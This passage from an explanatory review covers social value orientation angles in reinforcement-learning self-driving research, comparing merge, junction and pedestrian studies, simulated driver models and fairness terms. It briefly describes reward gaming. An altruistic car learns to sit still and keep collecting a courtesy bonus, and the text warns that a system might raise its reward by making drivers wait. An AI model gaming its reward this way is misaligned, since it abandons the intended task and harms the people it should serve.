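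Training on the neighbours' reward alone is closer to a test of altruism, since it corresponds to an angle of 90°. The reward is averaged over fewer cars, so the credit problem is milder, and the cars did learn to drive. They did better than selfish cars at the intersection and about as well at the bottleneck, but in the car park only 6.34% arrived. Peng and colleagues don't explain this result. Manoeuvring out of a parking space is slow and mostly benefits the car that does it, so a car trained only on its neighbours' reward may earn little for finishing.

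Toghi and colleagues mention counterfactual multi-agent training, which assigns credit directly by using the actions of all the agents and the full state of the simulation to judge each agent's contribution. They don't use it, because they assume each car sees only part of the road and calculates its own reward. Their large bonus for a successful merge does make credit easier to assign, since it produces a distinct signal soon after the cars make room.

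### Steering a style from recorded driving

A policy that learns by imitating competent drivers skips the early stage in which a car can barely steer. But recordings mix considerate and selfish drivers, and an algorithm that fits a single reward to all of them may learn a compromise, or whichever style it finds first. In the master's thesis *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, at Delft University of Technology, Koev (2026) proposes learning driving skill from everyone in the recordings while choosing the social style separately.

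The starting point is IQ-Learn, a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Like Toghi and colleagues' method, it trains a network to estimate the long-term value of each action, but it learns those values from demonstrations. The values imply a reward for each action, which is roughly the value of taking it minus the discounted value of the situation that follows. Many different rewards can explain the same driving. Koev adds a penalty that favours one of them:

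penalty = average of (implied reward − λ × target score)²

The target score is cos φ times the driver's own return (their discounted total reward) plus sin φ times a return for their effect on others. The number λ sets how strongly this score influences the policy. All the demonstrations still contribute to the ordinary imitation objective. Koev rejected the simpler idea of showing the algorithm more demonstrations from considerate drivers, because a considerate car can also learn from a selfish driver's skilful lane change.

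The reward for others, unlike the one in most SVO work, counts only what the car does to its neighbours near the junction, with a bonus for slowing down while others approach and a penalty for making them brake. Koev first tried the average reward of the other vehicles, but it couldn't distinguish prosocial from altruistic drivers (12.16 and 12.24 per episode). With the new reward, the averages were 0.68 and 1.76, which are in the right order, but individual episodes vary so much that the difference is still negligible on the standard scale that Koev uses.

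Koev tested the method at a simulated intersection. The demonstrations came in equal parts from simulated drivers that Koev had trained at 0°, 45° and 90°. Koev calculates a trained car's angle from its average total reward for its effect on others and its average total reward for itself. The angles in the third column of the table come from applying the same formula to the average returns that Koev lists for the demonstrators. The demonstrators' collision and arrival rates are in brackets.

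| Target angle | Measured angle | Demonstrators at that angle | Collisions | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | about −16° | 29% (29%) | 55% (70%) |
| 45° | 30° | about 8° | 23% (25%) | 46% (54%) |
| 90° | 131° | about 90° | 11% (29%) | 1% (0%) |

Without a target to guide it, the imitating car collided in 18.0% of episodes, arrived in 23.6%, and ran out of time in most of the rest. The target therefore changed the car's behaviour a good deal, although every version learned from the same recordings.

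It is less clear whether the cars reached their target angles. Koev describes 0° as a perfect match and 30° as close to 45°. But the drivers trained at 45° score only about 8° on this measure, because it reflects the resulting rewards, not how the driver weighted them. A car that weights its own and others' rewards equally will still produce mostly its own reward if it has few chances to help. Scores on the slider test differ from the weights in the same way. The steered 45° car scored closer to 45° than the drivers it was meant to resemble, which suggests that it either put more weight on others than they did or was simply slower.

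Koev argues that the 45° car had fewer collisions than its demonstrators because it also learned skills from the other two groups, but the difference is only 2 percentage points, smaller than the spread of 2.5 across repeated tests. The car also arrived less often than the demonstrators, and it had 50 collisions for every 100 arrivals, compared with their 46.

At 90° the car was stationary 71% of the time and ran out of time in 88% of episodes. The reward for others helps explain this, because it gives a bonus at every step in which the car is slow or stationary near the junction and other vehicles are close. When only this reward counts, the car can keep collecting the bonus by staying where it is, even if no one still needs it to wait. The altruistic demonstrators, trained directly on the same reward, never reached their destinations either.

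The steering changes the car's driving style only when its strength, λ, passes a threshold. In a smaller version of the problem, on a grid, Koev aimed for 0° and varied λ. Up to 0.5, the car kept the overcautious style it had learned without steering. From 1.0 upwards, it reliably switched to driving straight through. An engineer therefore has to make λ large enough to pass the threshold, but doesn't need to find an exact value. The threshold also makes λ a poor control for making a car slightly more or less considerate.

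A driver usually can't see where someone else is trying to go, so *SocialDriveGen* limits a driver's concern for others to their safety and comfort. Rewards taken from recordings are restricted in the same way.

That problem has not yet arisen for Koev's method, because the simulator could calculate both rewards exactly and every demonstrator had a known angle. Producing those demonstrators meant training a separate policy for 5 million simulated steps at each angle. An engineer with recordings of real people could skip this training, but would have to define both rewards for every type of junction and would have no true angle to check the result against.

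## Choosing the angle by experiment and checking the result

Writing 45° into a car's reward doesn't guarantee that the trained car will be considerate, and the formula gives no reason to prefer 45° to 30° or 60°. Researchers therefore train cars at several angles, put them through the same simulated traffic and compare the results. A careful comparison has six steps:

1. Decide before training which outcomes matter and how much each one counts.
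2. Train cars at angles across the whole range, then at closer intervals wherever their behaviour changes.
3. Repeat the training at each angle with several random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a network's initial weights and the traffic it meets.
4. Choose the angle using one set of test scenarios, and measure the chosen car's performance on another.
5. Test the car among drivers who behave differently from those in its training.
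6. Estimate the car's angle from its behaviour and compare it with the angle in its reward.

### Scoring a merge

Toghi and colleagues chose an angle by experiment for their motorway merge with four automated cars and 20 simulated human drivers. The researchers trained cars at many angles between 0° and 90°, then tested the trained cars in 2,000 episodes with a wider range of starting positions and speeds than in training. For each angle they calculated

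score = ξ × share of episodes with a crash + (1 − ξ) × share with a failed merge

and chose the angle with the lowest score. They set ξ to 0.5 so that neither measure would count for more than the other. The best angle lay between the extremes, but they show it only on a graph and don't state its value, so another team can't easily try the same setting.

The two measures are less separate than the formula suggests. Vehicles in this simulator can't stop on the motorway or the slip road, so a vehicle that fails to merge hits the barrier at the end. If every failed merge is also a crash, the score becomes

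score = share with a failed merge + ½ × share with only some other crash

A crash caused by a failed merge therefore counts twice as much as any other crash. On a real slip road, a driver who finds no gap can often stop and wait, which delays the driver but injures nobody. If a failed merge caused only a delay, there would be less reason for other cars to make sacrifices to prevent it, and the best angle might be lower.

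Toghi and colleagues describe their search as convex optimisation. A function of the angle is convex if its value halfway between any two angles is never higher than the average of its values at those two angles. Any local minimum of a convex function is also its lowest point, so a search that keeps moving to lower values will find it. The score is a convex combination of the two measures, meaning that the weights are positive and add up to 1, but that alone doesn't make the score convex in the angle.

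The invented merge is a counterexample. At 10° and 18°, the main-lane driver keeps speed and the two drivers' combined loss is 6 units. At 26°, the driver yields and the combined loss is 2. If the curve were convex, the loss at 18°, the midpoint, would be at most 4, but it is 6. The mistake does little harm in this study because the researchers tested many angles instead of relying on a downhill search. However, an engineer who tried to save training time by testing two nearby angles and moving towards the better one would see no difference between 10° and 18° and might stop there.

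### What the four-car result depends on

The gap in failed merges between four considerate cars and one also appears in crashes and distance travelled. Both groups use the chosen angle.

| Considerate cars | Failed merges | Episodes with a crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |
| Only one | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |

With 2,000 episodes, chance would usually move the 12.2% figure by no more than 1.5 percentage points, so the difference is real within this simulator. But it measures the value of having partners and doesn't show which angle is best.

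The size of the benefit from considerate cars also depends heavily on how the merging driver behaves. When the automated cars were individualistic, or cared only about one another, a human-driven vehicle failed to merge in most episodes. Toghi and colleagues suspected that their simulated human driver was too cautious to take the available gaps, so they replaced it with an automated car that accepted more risk. With individualistic cars around it, that car still failed to merge in more than a third of episodes, so the case for considerate cars still holds.

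The longer distances in the first row may only reflect the smaller number of crashes, so they don't establish that a car can slow down to let someone in without delaying the drivers behind it. If a crash stops vehicles or ends the episode early, it shortens the average distance. Crashes could explain the whole difference if cars in both groups covered about 348 metres in an episode without a crash and 241 metres in an episode with one. To find out whether yielding delays the drivers behind, the researchers would have to compare only the episodes without a crash.

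The large bonus for a successful merge makes the angle matter less, so a wide range of angles may have nearly the same low score, with the lowest determined by chance.

Luck of this kind makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose cars at ten different angles all have a true failure rate of 12%. If each has 2,000 test episodes, the lowest measured rate will be about 11% on average. With 100 episodes each, it will be about 7%. Measuring the chosen car's failure rate on a separate set of episodes would remove this bias. It would also help to report every angle whose score can't be reliably distinguished from the best, since a range such as 25° to 60° would be more useful to the next engineer than a single winner.

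### Three angles and a hundred merges

*RACE-SM* tests only three social value orientation angles for a car joining a motorway, with 100 merges at each. A conflict is a merge in which at least one driver brakes hard. Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their current speeds.

| Outcome | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicts | 9% | 2% | 7% |
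| Less than 10 seconds to collision with the vehicle ahead | 0% | 3% | 9% |
| Less than 10 seconds to collision with the vehicle behind | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Badly placed in the gap | 19% | 6% | 36% |
| Average speed at the merge | 21.4 m/s | 24.1 m/s | 24.7 m/s |

The paper's discussion swaps the two time-to-collision figures for 45°, but a second table in the paper repeats them as they are here.

The 45° car had the fewest conflicts, but the evidence that its true conflict rate is lower than the others' is weak. If cars at 45° and 90° had the same true rate, a difference as large as 2 conflicts against 7 would turn up about one time in six. For 2 against 9, the figure is about one in seventeen. The placement results are much less likely to be due to chance.

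These calculations assume that each trained car is typical of cars trained at its angle. A second training run at 90° could produce a car that drives noticeably differently. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, success rates often varied by several percentage points between runs with the same settings. If runs at one angle have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between single runs at two angles has a standard deviation of about 4 points, no matter how much each car is tested. Averaging eight runs at each angle would reduce that to 1.5 points.

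The 90° car's trouble is partly due to how the reward is divided. The penalty for approaching the vehicle ahead too fast is part of the car's own reward, although it also protects the driver in front, so it disappears at 90°. The car then merges at high speed and has to brake. It was the one braking hard in four of its seven conflicts. If an engineer moved that penalty into the others' reward, 90° might work better.

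The poor placement may have a similar explanation. The reward treats a car as perfectly centred if it has more than 40 metres both ahead and behind. A car that enters a very long gap near one end therefore loses no reward, but the test still counts it as badly placed. Altruistic cars have the strongest incentive to choose long gaps, because the others' reward rises with the size of the gap.

*RACE-SM* also tests the 45° car in lighter and heavier traffic. The car had no collisions in either, and conflicts rose from 2% to 5% in the heaviest traffic. The paper didn't test the other two cars in these conditions, so the results show that the 45° car can handle more traffic but not that 45° is still the best choice.

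Testing three angles is not enough to choose a setting. The 45° setting did better than either extreme, but 20° or 65° might have done better still. Behaviour can change abruptly at one angle and hardly at all over the next 50°, so testing only three angles could miss both the best setting and a bad one.

### Where the middle does badly

Experiments with pedestrians cover the range more evenly, and they don't favour the middle. In *Human-centric Autonomous Driving in an AV-Pedestrian Interactive Environment Using SVO* (2021), Crosato, Wei and colleagues trained nine cars, at angles from 0° to 80° in steps of 10°, to drive along a straight road where one pedestrian usually wanted to cross. They tested every car in 100 episodes with the same starting conditions, so no car met easier pedestrians than another.

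No car hit anyone, and the average minimum distance between car and pedestrian tended to grow with the angle, but the researchers saw no clear change in behaviour below about 30°. Cars at low angles drove through before the pedestrian could step out. At 80° the car stopped almost at once, and cars at high angles slowed even for pedestrians who were only walking along the pavement.

At 50° the car alternated between speeding up and slowing down, the pedestrian hesitated in response, and sometimes neither would go. Average journey time therefore rose with the angle at first but fell again above 60°, because a car that clearly gives way gets through the encounter sooner than one that wavers. An engineer who mainly wanted to avoid confusion would choose an angle well above or below 50° in this setting.

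Crosato and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with a more realistic pedestrian and five angles from 0° to 80°. They trained a car at each angle with each of two algorithms, soft actor-critic and proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can change the policy. They tested all ten cars in 1,000 episodes with a pedestrian who reacted to the car and 1,000 with one who ignored it. The minimum distance again grew with the angle.

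With the same angles and reward, cars trained with soft actor-critic stopped much earlier and kept a larger distance from the pedestrian than cars trained with proximal policy optimisation. The researchers gave both algorithms about 150 minutes of computing time, which allowed 2.5 million training steps for proximal policy optimisation but only 250,000 for soft actor-critic, and some of the soft actor-critic cars were still changing their behaviour when training ended. An engineer who switches algorithms may therefore need to check the chosen angle again.

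The absence of collisions is good news, but it doesn't show which angles are better. The true collision rate could also still be unacceptable on a real road. After 100 episodes without a collision, it could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 1,000, it could be as high as 0.3%, or one collision in 330 encounters.

### How far the experiments agree

| Study | Scenario | Angles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
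| Toghi and colleagues | Merge, four automated cars | Many, 0° to 90° | Fewest crashes and failed merges between the extremes |
| *RACE-SM* | Merge, one automated car | 0°, 45°, 90° | Fewest conflicts at 45° |
| Crosato and colleagues, 2021 | One pedestrian | 0° to 80°, steps of 10° | More distance at higher angles, hesitation at 50° |
| Crosato and colleagues, 2022 | One pedestrian | 0° to 80°, steps of 20° | More distance at higher angles |

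In both merging studies, a mixture of self-interest and altruism worked better than either extreme, and Peng and colleagues' roundabout pilot suggests the same. This finding is weaker than it looks, because the merging vehicle and the traffic around it all need the automated car to keep moving. In Toghi and colleagues' design, the car's incentive to travel fast and smoothly is part of its reward for itself, which disappears at 90°. The best angle is therefore almost certain to lie between the extremes, but it could as easily be 15° as 70°.

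The pedestrian studies differ partly because of what they measure. Minimum distance favours the most considerate car almost by definition, while failed merges and hard braking also count against a car that is considerate but clumsy. The situations also differ. On a motorway, nobody can wait for long, and speed and position often determine who goes first, whereas at a crossing the car and the pedestrian can each stop and wait for the other, so a half-hearted offer to give way can leave both waiting.

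Angles don't carry over between studies either, because each study measures rewards in its own units. If the 2021 pedestrian study had doubled the reward for the pedestrian's progress, the change in behaviour that appeared at about 30° would have appeared at about 16°.

### Testing among unfamiliar drivers

A car can do well in testing by learning the habits of the simulated drivers it trained with. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* by varying the simulated drivers. They used four automated cars, 18 simulated human drivers, and a human-driven vehicle that had to join or leave the motorway. The human drivers were aggressive, moderate, conservative or a random mixture. The two manoeuvres and four kinds of traffic made eight environments, and the researchers trained cars in each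 one and tested them in all eight.

They combined safety and efficiency into one error score:

error = ⅔ × percentage of episodes with a crash + ⅓ × percentage shortfall from the greatest possible distance

A car that crashed in 3% of episodes and fell 6% short of the greatest distance would score 4%. The researchers chose the weights by judgement, but they also show crashes and distance separately, so readers who disagree can apply their own.

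Cars did best in the environment they had trained in. They did worst when they had trained among conservative drivers and then met aggressive ones. Valiente and colleagues think these cars had learned to rely on human drivers to make room, which aggressive drivers didn't do. Training among moderate or mixed drivers transferred best, because the cars had practised with drivers who gave way and drivers who didn't. An engineer who doesn't know how local people drive should therefore avoid training cars only among conservative drivers.

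In *RACE-SM*, half of the human drivers in the right-hand motorway lane were uncooperative during training, but only a quarter were during testing. The test results could therefore overstate how well the car would do where more drivers refuse to make room.

Valiente and colleagues also found that the advantage of considerate cars over individualistic ones grew as the human drivers became more aggressive. That makes sense because conservative drivers leave room for a merging vehicle whatever the automated cars do. The benefit of a given angle therefore depends on local driving habits. The researchers tuned the considerate cars to one angle, following the approach in the four-car study, and didn't report a separate sweep of angles for each kind of driver. Their results show that a car with a fixed angle can adapt to new traffic, but not whether a higher or lower angle would work better in aggressive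 traffic.

The tested cars had a safety filter that replaced any action that would leave too little time before a collision, so their crash rates depend on both the filter and what the cars learned. To measure how the angle affects safety, an engineer would need to run each test both with and without the filter and count how often it intervened.

### What simulated drivers leave out

Toghi et al. and Valiente et al. both simulate human drivers with two formulas. MOBIL determines when a driver changes lanes. The Intelligent Driver Model sets acceleration from the driver's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast that gap is closing. The table lists some of Valiente et al.'s settings.

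| Setting | Aggressive | Moderate | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness factor | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Time gap to the vehicle ahead | 0.5 s | 1 s | 3 s |
| Minimum distance | 1 m | 2 m | 6 m |
| Maximum acceleration | 7 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| Hardest braking a lane change may force on the driver behind | 12 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 2 m/s² |

They found these values by simulating many combinations and sorting the resulting drivers by aggressiveness, using a separate measure of speeding and sudden lane changes. The procedure does not compare the simulated drivers with recordings of real ones. Some of the values are extreme. An acceleration of 7 m/s² would take a car from rest to 100 km/h in four seconds, and braking at 12 m/s² is harder than ordinary tyres allow even on a dry road.

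Valiente and colleagues argue that aggressiveness differs from selfishness, since a selfish driver may drive cautiously to protect themselves. But their aggressive drivers have no politeness and their conservative drivers have the most, so aggressiveness and selfishness increase together. A further test varied the lane-change and acceleration settings separately, and considerate cars helped more as either set became more aggressive. Because the lane-change settings include both politeness and the braking limit, this test can't isolate the effect of politeness.

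A simulated driver can also look courteous without making any decision about others. At 30 m/s, a conservative driver tries to stay about 96 metres behind the vehicle ahead, and an aggressive driver about 16 metres. The longer gap gives a merging vehicle plenty of room even if the driver behind it has no interest in helping. Real drivers who follow closely may still slow down when they see someone nearing the end of the slip road.

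The acceleration formula can't reproduce that kind of courtesy. It responds only to the vehicle ahead in the same lane, so the simulated driver doesn't slow down for someone on the slip road. Politeness applies only when the driver considers a lane change, and it covers the followers in the old and new lanes, not the merging driver. Toghi and colleagues report that their automated cars learned not to count on human drivers to slow down. The researchers link this to evidence that people are often selfish, but the cars would have learned the same thing from these formulas even if every simulated human had been altruistic.

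The politeness factor also does not accurately reflect the SVO angle. Toghi and colleagues draw each human driver's angle from experimental data on people and use sin φ as the politeness factor, although politeness corresponds to tan φ. A driver with an angle of 45° therefore has a politeness of 0.71 and changes lanes as the mixture formula would predict for someone at 35.3°. A driver at 90° has a politeness of 1, which corresponds to 45°, so no simulated driver gives others more weight than themselves, however altruistic the people in the data are.

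More realistic formulas would still leave another problem. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, point out that a model of human drivers learned from traffic without automated cars may not hold once drivers start encountering such cars. A driver might cut in more closely because they trust an automated car to brake, or leave it extra room because they don't know what it will do.

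### Comparing the set angle with the inferred angle

Even in a familiar simulator, a car may not learn the trade-off its designer specified. When Crosato and colleagues first trained cars with their cautious simulated pedestrian, every car drove aggressively, including those with angles close to 90°. Anyone checking only the angle in the reward would have classified those cars as altruistic. The pedestrian seldom stepped out, so the cars had little chance to learn that braking would let someone cross and bring more reward. The researchers fixed this by using a reckless pedestrian who always crossed for the first half of training and the cautious one for the second half.

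*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* calculates the angle from the rewards that both road users end up with. An angle calculated this way is a poor check on the weights behind a decision.

Suppose an observer of the invented merge measures each driver's reward upwards from that driver's own worst option, so that no score is negative. If the main-lane driver yields, that driver scores 5 and the merging driver scores 8, which gives an angle of 58° whether the main-lane driver's true angle is 20° or 75°. The observer would calculate 16° for an individualist who keeps speed and 0° for a competitive driver who blocks.

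A better check is to find the point at which the car switches between yielding and keeping speed. The engineer runs a simulated merge twice from the same moment, forcing the car to yield in one run and keep speed in the other. Comparing the runs shows how much reward the car loses by yielding and how much the merging driver gains. The engineer discounts later rewards as in training and, if the traffic is random, averages over many pairs of runs. Then the engineer lets the trained car choose, and repeats the test in merges where the other driver has more or less to gain.

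Suppose the car always loses 2 units by yielding. A car set to 30° should keep its speed when the merging driver would gain 3 units and yield when that driver would gain 4, because the switching point is 2 ÷ tan 30°, or about 3.5. If the car starts to yield only when the other driver would gain 6, it is driving like a car set to 18.4°. If it yields in some merges where the gain is 3 but doesn't yield in others where the gain is 5, no single angle describes it well. The network may have learned to respond to something irrelevant, such as the colour-coded lane the car is in.

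Which rewards to use for this check depends on what the engineer wants to learn. The training rewards show whether the car learned the intended trade-off. Rewards estimated from human driving, which Schwarting and colleagues use, show how considerate the car would look to an observer who judges people by the same standard. A car could pass the first check and still look selfish on the second if, for instance, its designer gave too little weight to the discomfort of being made to brake.

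### Tests with people

All these experiments took place in simulation, with simulated road users. The 2022 pedestrian study used human data once, when Crosato and colleagues compared their simulated pedestrian with results from two earlier experiments, one in virtual reality, on which gaps in traffic people will accept. The simulated pedestrian's decisions were broadly in line with both. That supports the model of when someone starts to cross, but it doesn't show how people would respond to a car set to 20° or 60°. The researchers planned to put people into a virtual-reality version of the encounter next.

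Such a trial could answer questions that the simulations can't. Participants would meet cars set to several angles, in random order and without knowing each car's setting. The researchers could record how much time each side lost and how often anyone braked hard or stepped back. They could also pause the encounter and ask participants who they expected to go first, which would test whether a more considerate car is also easier to predict. The trial could start with the hesitation at 50°, because real people might resolve the standoff with a glance or a wave, or might get confused and hesitate even longer than the simulated pedestrian did.

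Participants would need to meet each car more than once, because people take time to discover that a car always gives way. Crosato and colleagues warn that other road users can exploit an overly cautious car. A participant who waits on the first day may step out in front of the car by the tenth, and the angle that worked best at the start may then cause the longest delays.

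## What a single angle leaves out and what can be added

Even a car that follows its angle exactly scores each option using only a sum of two numbers with fixed weights. This sum leaves out some things that people care about on the road, such as whether both drivers share a delay or whether the other driver was considerate a minute ago. Researchers have proposed extra terms for several of these.

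### Equal and unequal shares

Suppose a car has three options: 4 units of reward each for itself and another driver, 8 for itself and none for the other driver, or none for itself and 8 for the other driver. At 45°, all three have a utility of 5.66. At 44°, the option that gives the car all 8 units scores highest, and at 46°, the one that gives the other driver all 8 does. No angle makes the equal split the single best choice.

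Many people would choose it, including the 54% of consistently prosocial respondents whom Murphy and colleagues found closer to wanting equal shares. Paul Van Lange proposed in 1999 that prosocial people want both a large joint outcome and equal outcomes. His integrative model adds a third term to the weighted sum:

utility = w₁ × own outcome + w₂ × other's outcome + w₃ × equality of outcomes

Psychologists disagree about the balance between the two motives. *How do individuals evaluate and respond to proequality decision makers* contrasts Van Lange's view with a 2006 argument by Eek and Gärling that a prosocial orientation reflects a dislike of inequality more than a wish to maximise the total. *A New Look at the Theory of Social Value Orientations* (2008) also stresses equality for prosocial people. But individualists may care about equality too. In *Are prosocials unique in their egalitarianism*,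 van den Bergh, Dewitte and de Cremer (2006) report two experiments in which individualists also gave up personal gains when outcomes were unequal. If drivers behave the same way, even a correct estimate of someone's angle won't show how much they care about fairness.

A simple version for driving subtracts a penalty for the gap between the two rewards:

U = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward − γ × |own reward − other's reward|

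With φ at 45° and γ at 0.2, the option (4, 4) still scores 5.66, but (8, 0) drops to 4.06. The car would even choose (4, 4) over (11, 0), though not over (12, 0).

The weight on the inequality penalty, γ, can't be too large. If γ is above sin φ, the car turns down a gain for a driver who is already better off, even when the car would lose nothing. If γ is above cos φ, a car that is ahead gives up some of its own reward even when this doesn't help the other driver. At φ = 45° both limits are 0.71, but at 20° the lower one is 0.34. A crash that harms both drivers equally carries no inequality penalty, which is another reason to keep collisions out of the trade-off.

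An engineer also has to decide when to start counting each driver's gains and losses. Adding 10 units to all of one driver's scores doesn't affect how the basic formula ranks the options, but it changes the gap between the drivers. In the invented merge, yielding narrows the gap from 6 units to 2. If the main-lane driver has already lost 10 units in a traffic jam and the engineer counts the whole journey, keeping speed gives (−10, −6) and yielding gives (−12, 0), so yielding widens the gap from 4 to 12. At 45°, a γ above 0.35 would then make the car keep its speed.

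Counting over longer periods makes most sense when the same people keep losing. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026) studied coordinated automated fleets using road networks and taxi demand from real cities. Delays were unequal across trips from different areas, more so when demand was high, and in some settings across trips of different lengths. Minimising only total delay doesn't penalise this inequality. At a junction, the person who loses out may be the driver of a single car on a side road. *Courteous Behavior of Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore gives a larger reward for letting through vehicles that have been travelling longer. This protects the waiting driver without measuring inequality directly, but an engineer should check that the system can't increase its reward by making someone wait.

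### An angle that depends on who is ahead

Economists often give separate weights to being behind and being ahead. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) trains agents with a formula by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which for two people is

U = own reward − α × amount behind − β × amount ahead

Fehr and Schmidt argue that α is usually larger than β, because people mind being behind more than being ahead.

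The formula amounts to two SVO angles. Someone who is ahead weights their own reward by 1 − β and the other person's by β. Someone who is behind weights their own reward by 1 + α and the other person's by −α. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, the same person behaves like a 45° driver when ahead and a −26.6° driver when behind.

An observer using the basic formula would conclude that this person had switched from prosocial to competitive, although their preferences hadn't changed. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) makes the general point that when a model has no term for social comparison, its other terms absorb the effect. Two studies that both report an "altruism" value may therefore be measuring different things.

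### Combining altruism and fairness in training

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, tested both motives together in two grid-world games, neither of which involves driving. Their agents maximise

U = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where own and other's are the total rewards each agent can expect from that point on. The number a sets how selfish the agent is. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of ρ penalise inequality. With a at ½ and ρ at 0.5, the option (4, 4) scores 4 and (8, 0) scores only 2.

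In the game Cleanup, two agents collect apples, which stop growing unless one of them leaves the orchard to clean a river. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent does best if the other cleans. The table gives results from ten training runs per method, in a hard version where cleaning fails half the time.

| What each agent maximises | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Combined reward per step |
|---|---|---|
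| Own reward | 0 | 0.12 |
| Average of both rewards | 0 | 0.18 |
| Own reward with Fehr–Schmidt penalties | 2 | 0.14 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 | 0.31 |

The last row changes both the angle and ρ. Its agents give 70% of the weight to the other agent, equivalent to an angle of 67°, whereas averaging corresponds to 45°. Wei and colleagues also varied the two settings separately. Making agents less selfish increased the amount of cleaning, but at the extreme the work and the rewards became very unequal. Lowering ρ made both more equal and had no significant effect on the total amount of cleaning. In the second game, Harvest, where agents have to avoid stripping apple patches bare, the fairness term made little difference because even selfish agents shared the apples almost equally.

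The method needs a change before anyone uses it for driving, where many rewards are losses such as delay. Wei and colleagues apply their formula to gains and losses separately and subtract the second result from the first. With the same settings as before, a loss of 4 for each agent scores −4, but a loss of 8 for one and none for the other scores −2. The setting that equalises gains therefore favours concentrating losses on one agent. This hardly matters when agents mostly collect apples, but a car trained this way might impose the whole delay on one driver. Using an exponent above 1 for losses would fix this. With an exponent of 2, the shared loss still scores −4 and the unequal one scores −5.66.

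### Responding to how the other driver behaved

Caring about equality is different from returning a favour. *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that inequality penalties can treat cooperators and defectors alike if they have earned the same reward.

Suppose two drivers each want to merge in front of a self-driving car, and each would gain 6 units if the car gave up 2. A minute ago, the first driver made room for the car and the second sped up to shut it out. A car with a fixed angle treats them the same way because the gains and losses are the same, and it yields only if its angle is above 18.4°. A reciprocal car could start with tan φ at 0.35, add 0.1 for a driver who has helped it and subtract 0.1 for one who has refused. Its angle would be 24.2° for the first driver, so it would yield, and 14.0° for the second, so it would keep its speed.

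This would give people less reason to exploit a considerate car. Wei and colleagues list their agents' tendency not to punish free riders as a limitation, because punishment helps maintain cooperation among people. But most drivers on a motorway never knowingly meet again, so withholding courtesy is unlikely to teach them anything. The car may also misjudge why someone refused. Two reciprocal cars could respond to each other's refusals by becoming steadily less considerate.

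*Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes judging other agents by their effects instead. Each agent compares the present situation with an estimate of what it would have been without another agent, then scales the other agent's reward by the difference. In traffic, the difference might be the congestion a vehicle causes. This method avoids guessing at motives, but a heavy lorry that can't go any faster would appear to cause a lot of congestion even if its driver was polite.

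People do respond to an automated car's behaviour during an encounter. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) models drivers' acceleration in a driving simulator as a function of what both vehicles were doing. Drivers responded significantly differently to cars that yielded, cars that didn't, and cars that adapted to them. A car needs to anticipate such responses, but these results don't show that a driver would return a favour in a later encounter.

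### Low concern for everyone

*The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) explains that the SVO angle comes from rescaling a person's two weights so that their squares add up to 1. This discards the overall size of the weights, which matters when the driver also wants something that the weights don't apply to.

*SocialDriveGen* restores the missing size with a second setting, λ:

reward = λ × (cos φ × own intrinsic reward + sin φ × other's intrinsic reward) + own task reward

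The intrinsic reward covers safety, comfort and ordinary good driving, such as keeping to the lane and holding a steady speed. The task might be a lane change. The method's two axes are a driver's concern for themselves, λ cos φ, and their concern for others, λ sin φ. A selfish driver has high concern for themselves and low concern for others, while a reckless driver has low concern for both.

Suppose a driver who squeezes into a short gap gains 3 units towards their task but loses 5 in safety and comfort, while the other driver loses 4 in safety and comfort. A selfish driver with λ at 1 and φ at 0° would end up 2 units worse off, so they would stay where they are. If λ is 0.3 instead, squeezing in is worth +1.5 to the same driver. With φ at 45° and λ still at 0.3, it is worth +1.1, so a driver who weighs others equally with themselves can still endanger both.

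The mixture leaves out the other driver's task because drivers usually can't observe it, but a driver on a slip road that is about to end clearly needs to merge. In the invented merge, the merging driver loses 6 units when the main-lane driver keeps speed. Suppose that 2 of those units are for hard braking and 4 are for arriving late, and that the 2 units the main-lane driver loses by yielding are also for arriving late. With λ at 1, yielding then scores −2 and keeping speed scores −2 sin φ, which is never lower than −2. The main-lane driver would therefore not prefer to yield at any angle up to 90°, although under the basic formula they yield from 18.4°.

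The method generates traffic scenarios for testing self-driving systems, rather than controlling a car. It starts from recordings in the Argoverse 2 collection. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, describes the recorded scene, picks two vehicles likely to interact and proposes a manoeuvre for each. A language model turns each proposal into a task reward. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic paths in many small steps, then generates movements for all the vehicles together. At every step, the method scores candidate paths by predicting what each will look like without noise and keeps more of the high-scoring ones, selecting more strictly as the noise disappears.

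The table shows how the two settings affected the scenarios. Close interactions are those in which the time to collision fell below 4 seconds.

| λ | φ | Close interactions | Maximum acceleration | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0° | 67.27% | 8.11 m/s² | 0.37 |
| 1.0 | 45° | 63.64% | 7.97 m/s² | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | −45° | 72.73% | 8.16 m/s² | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0° | 65.45% | 8.17 m/s² | 0.60 |
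| 0.3 | 0° | 69.09% | 8.28 m/s² | 0.69 |

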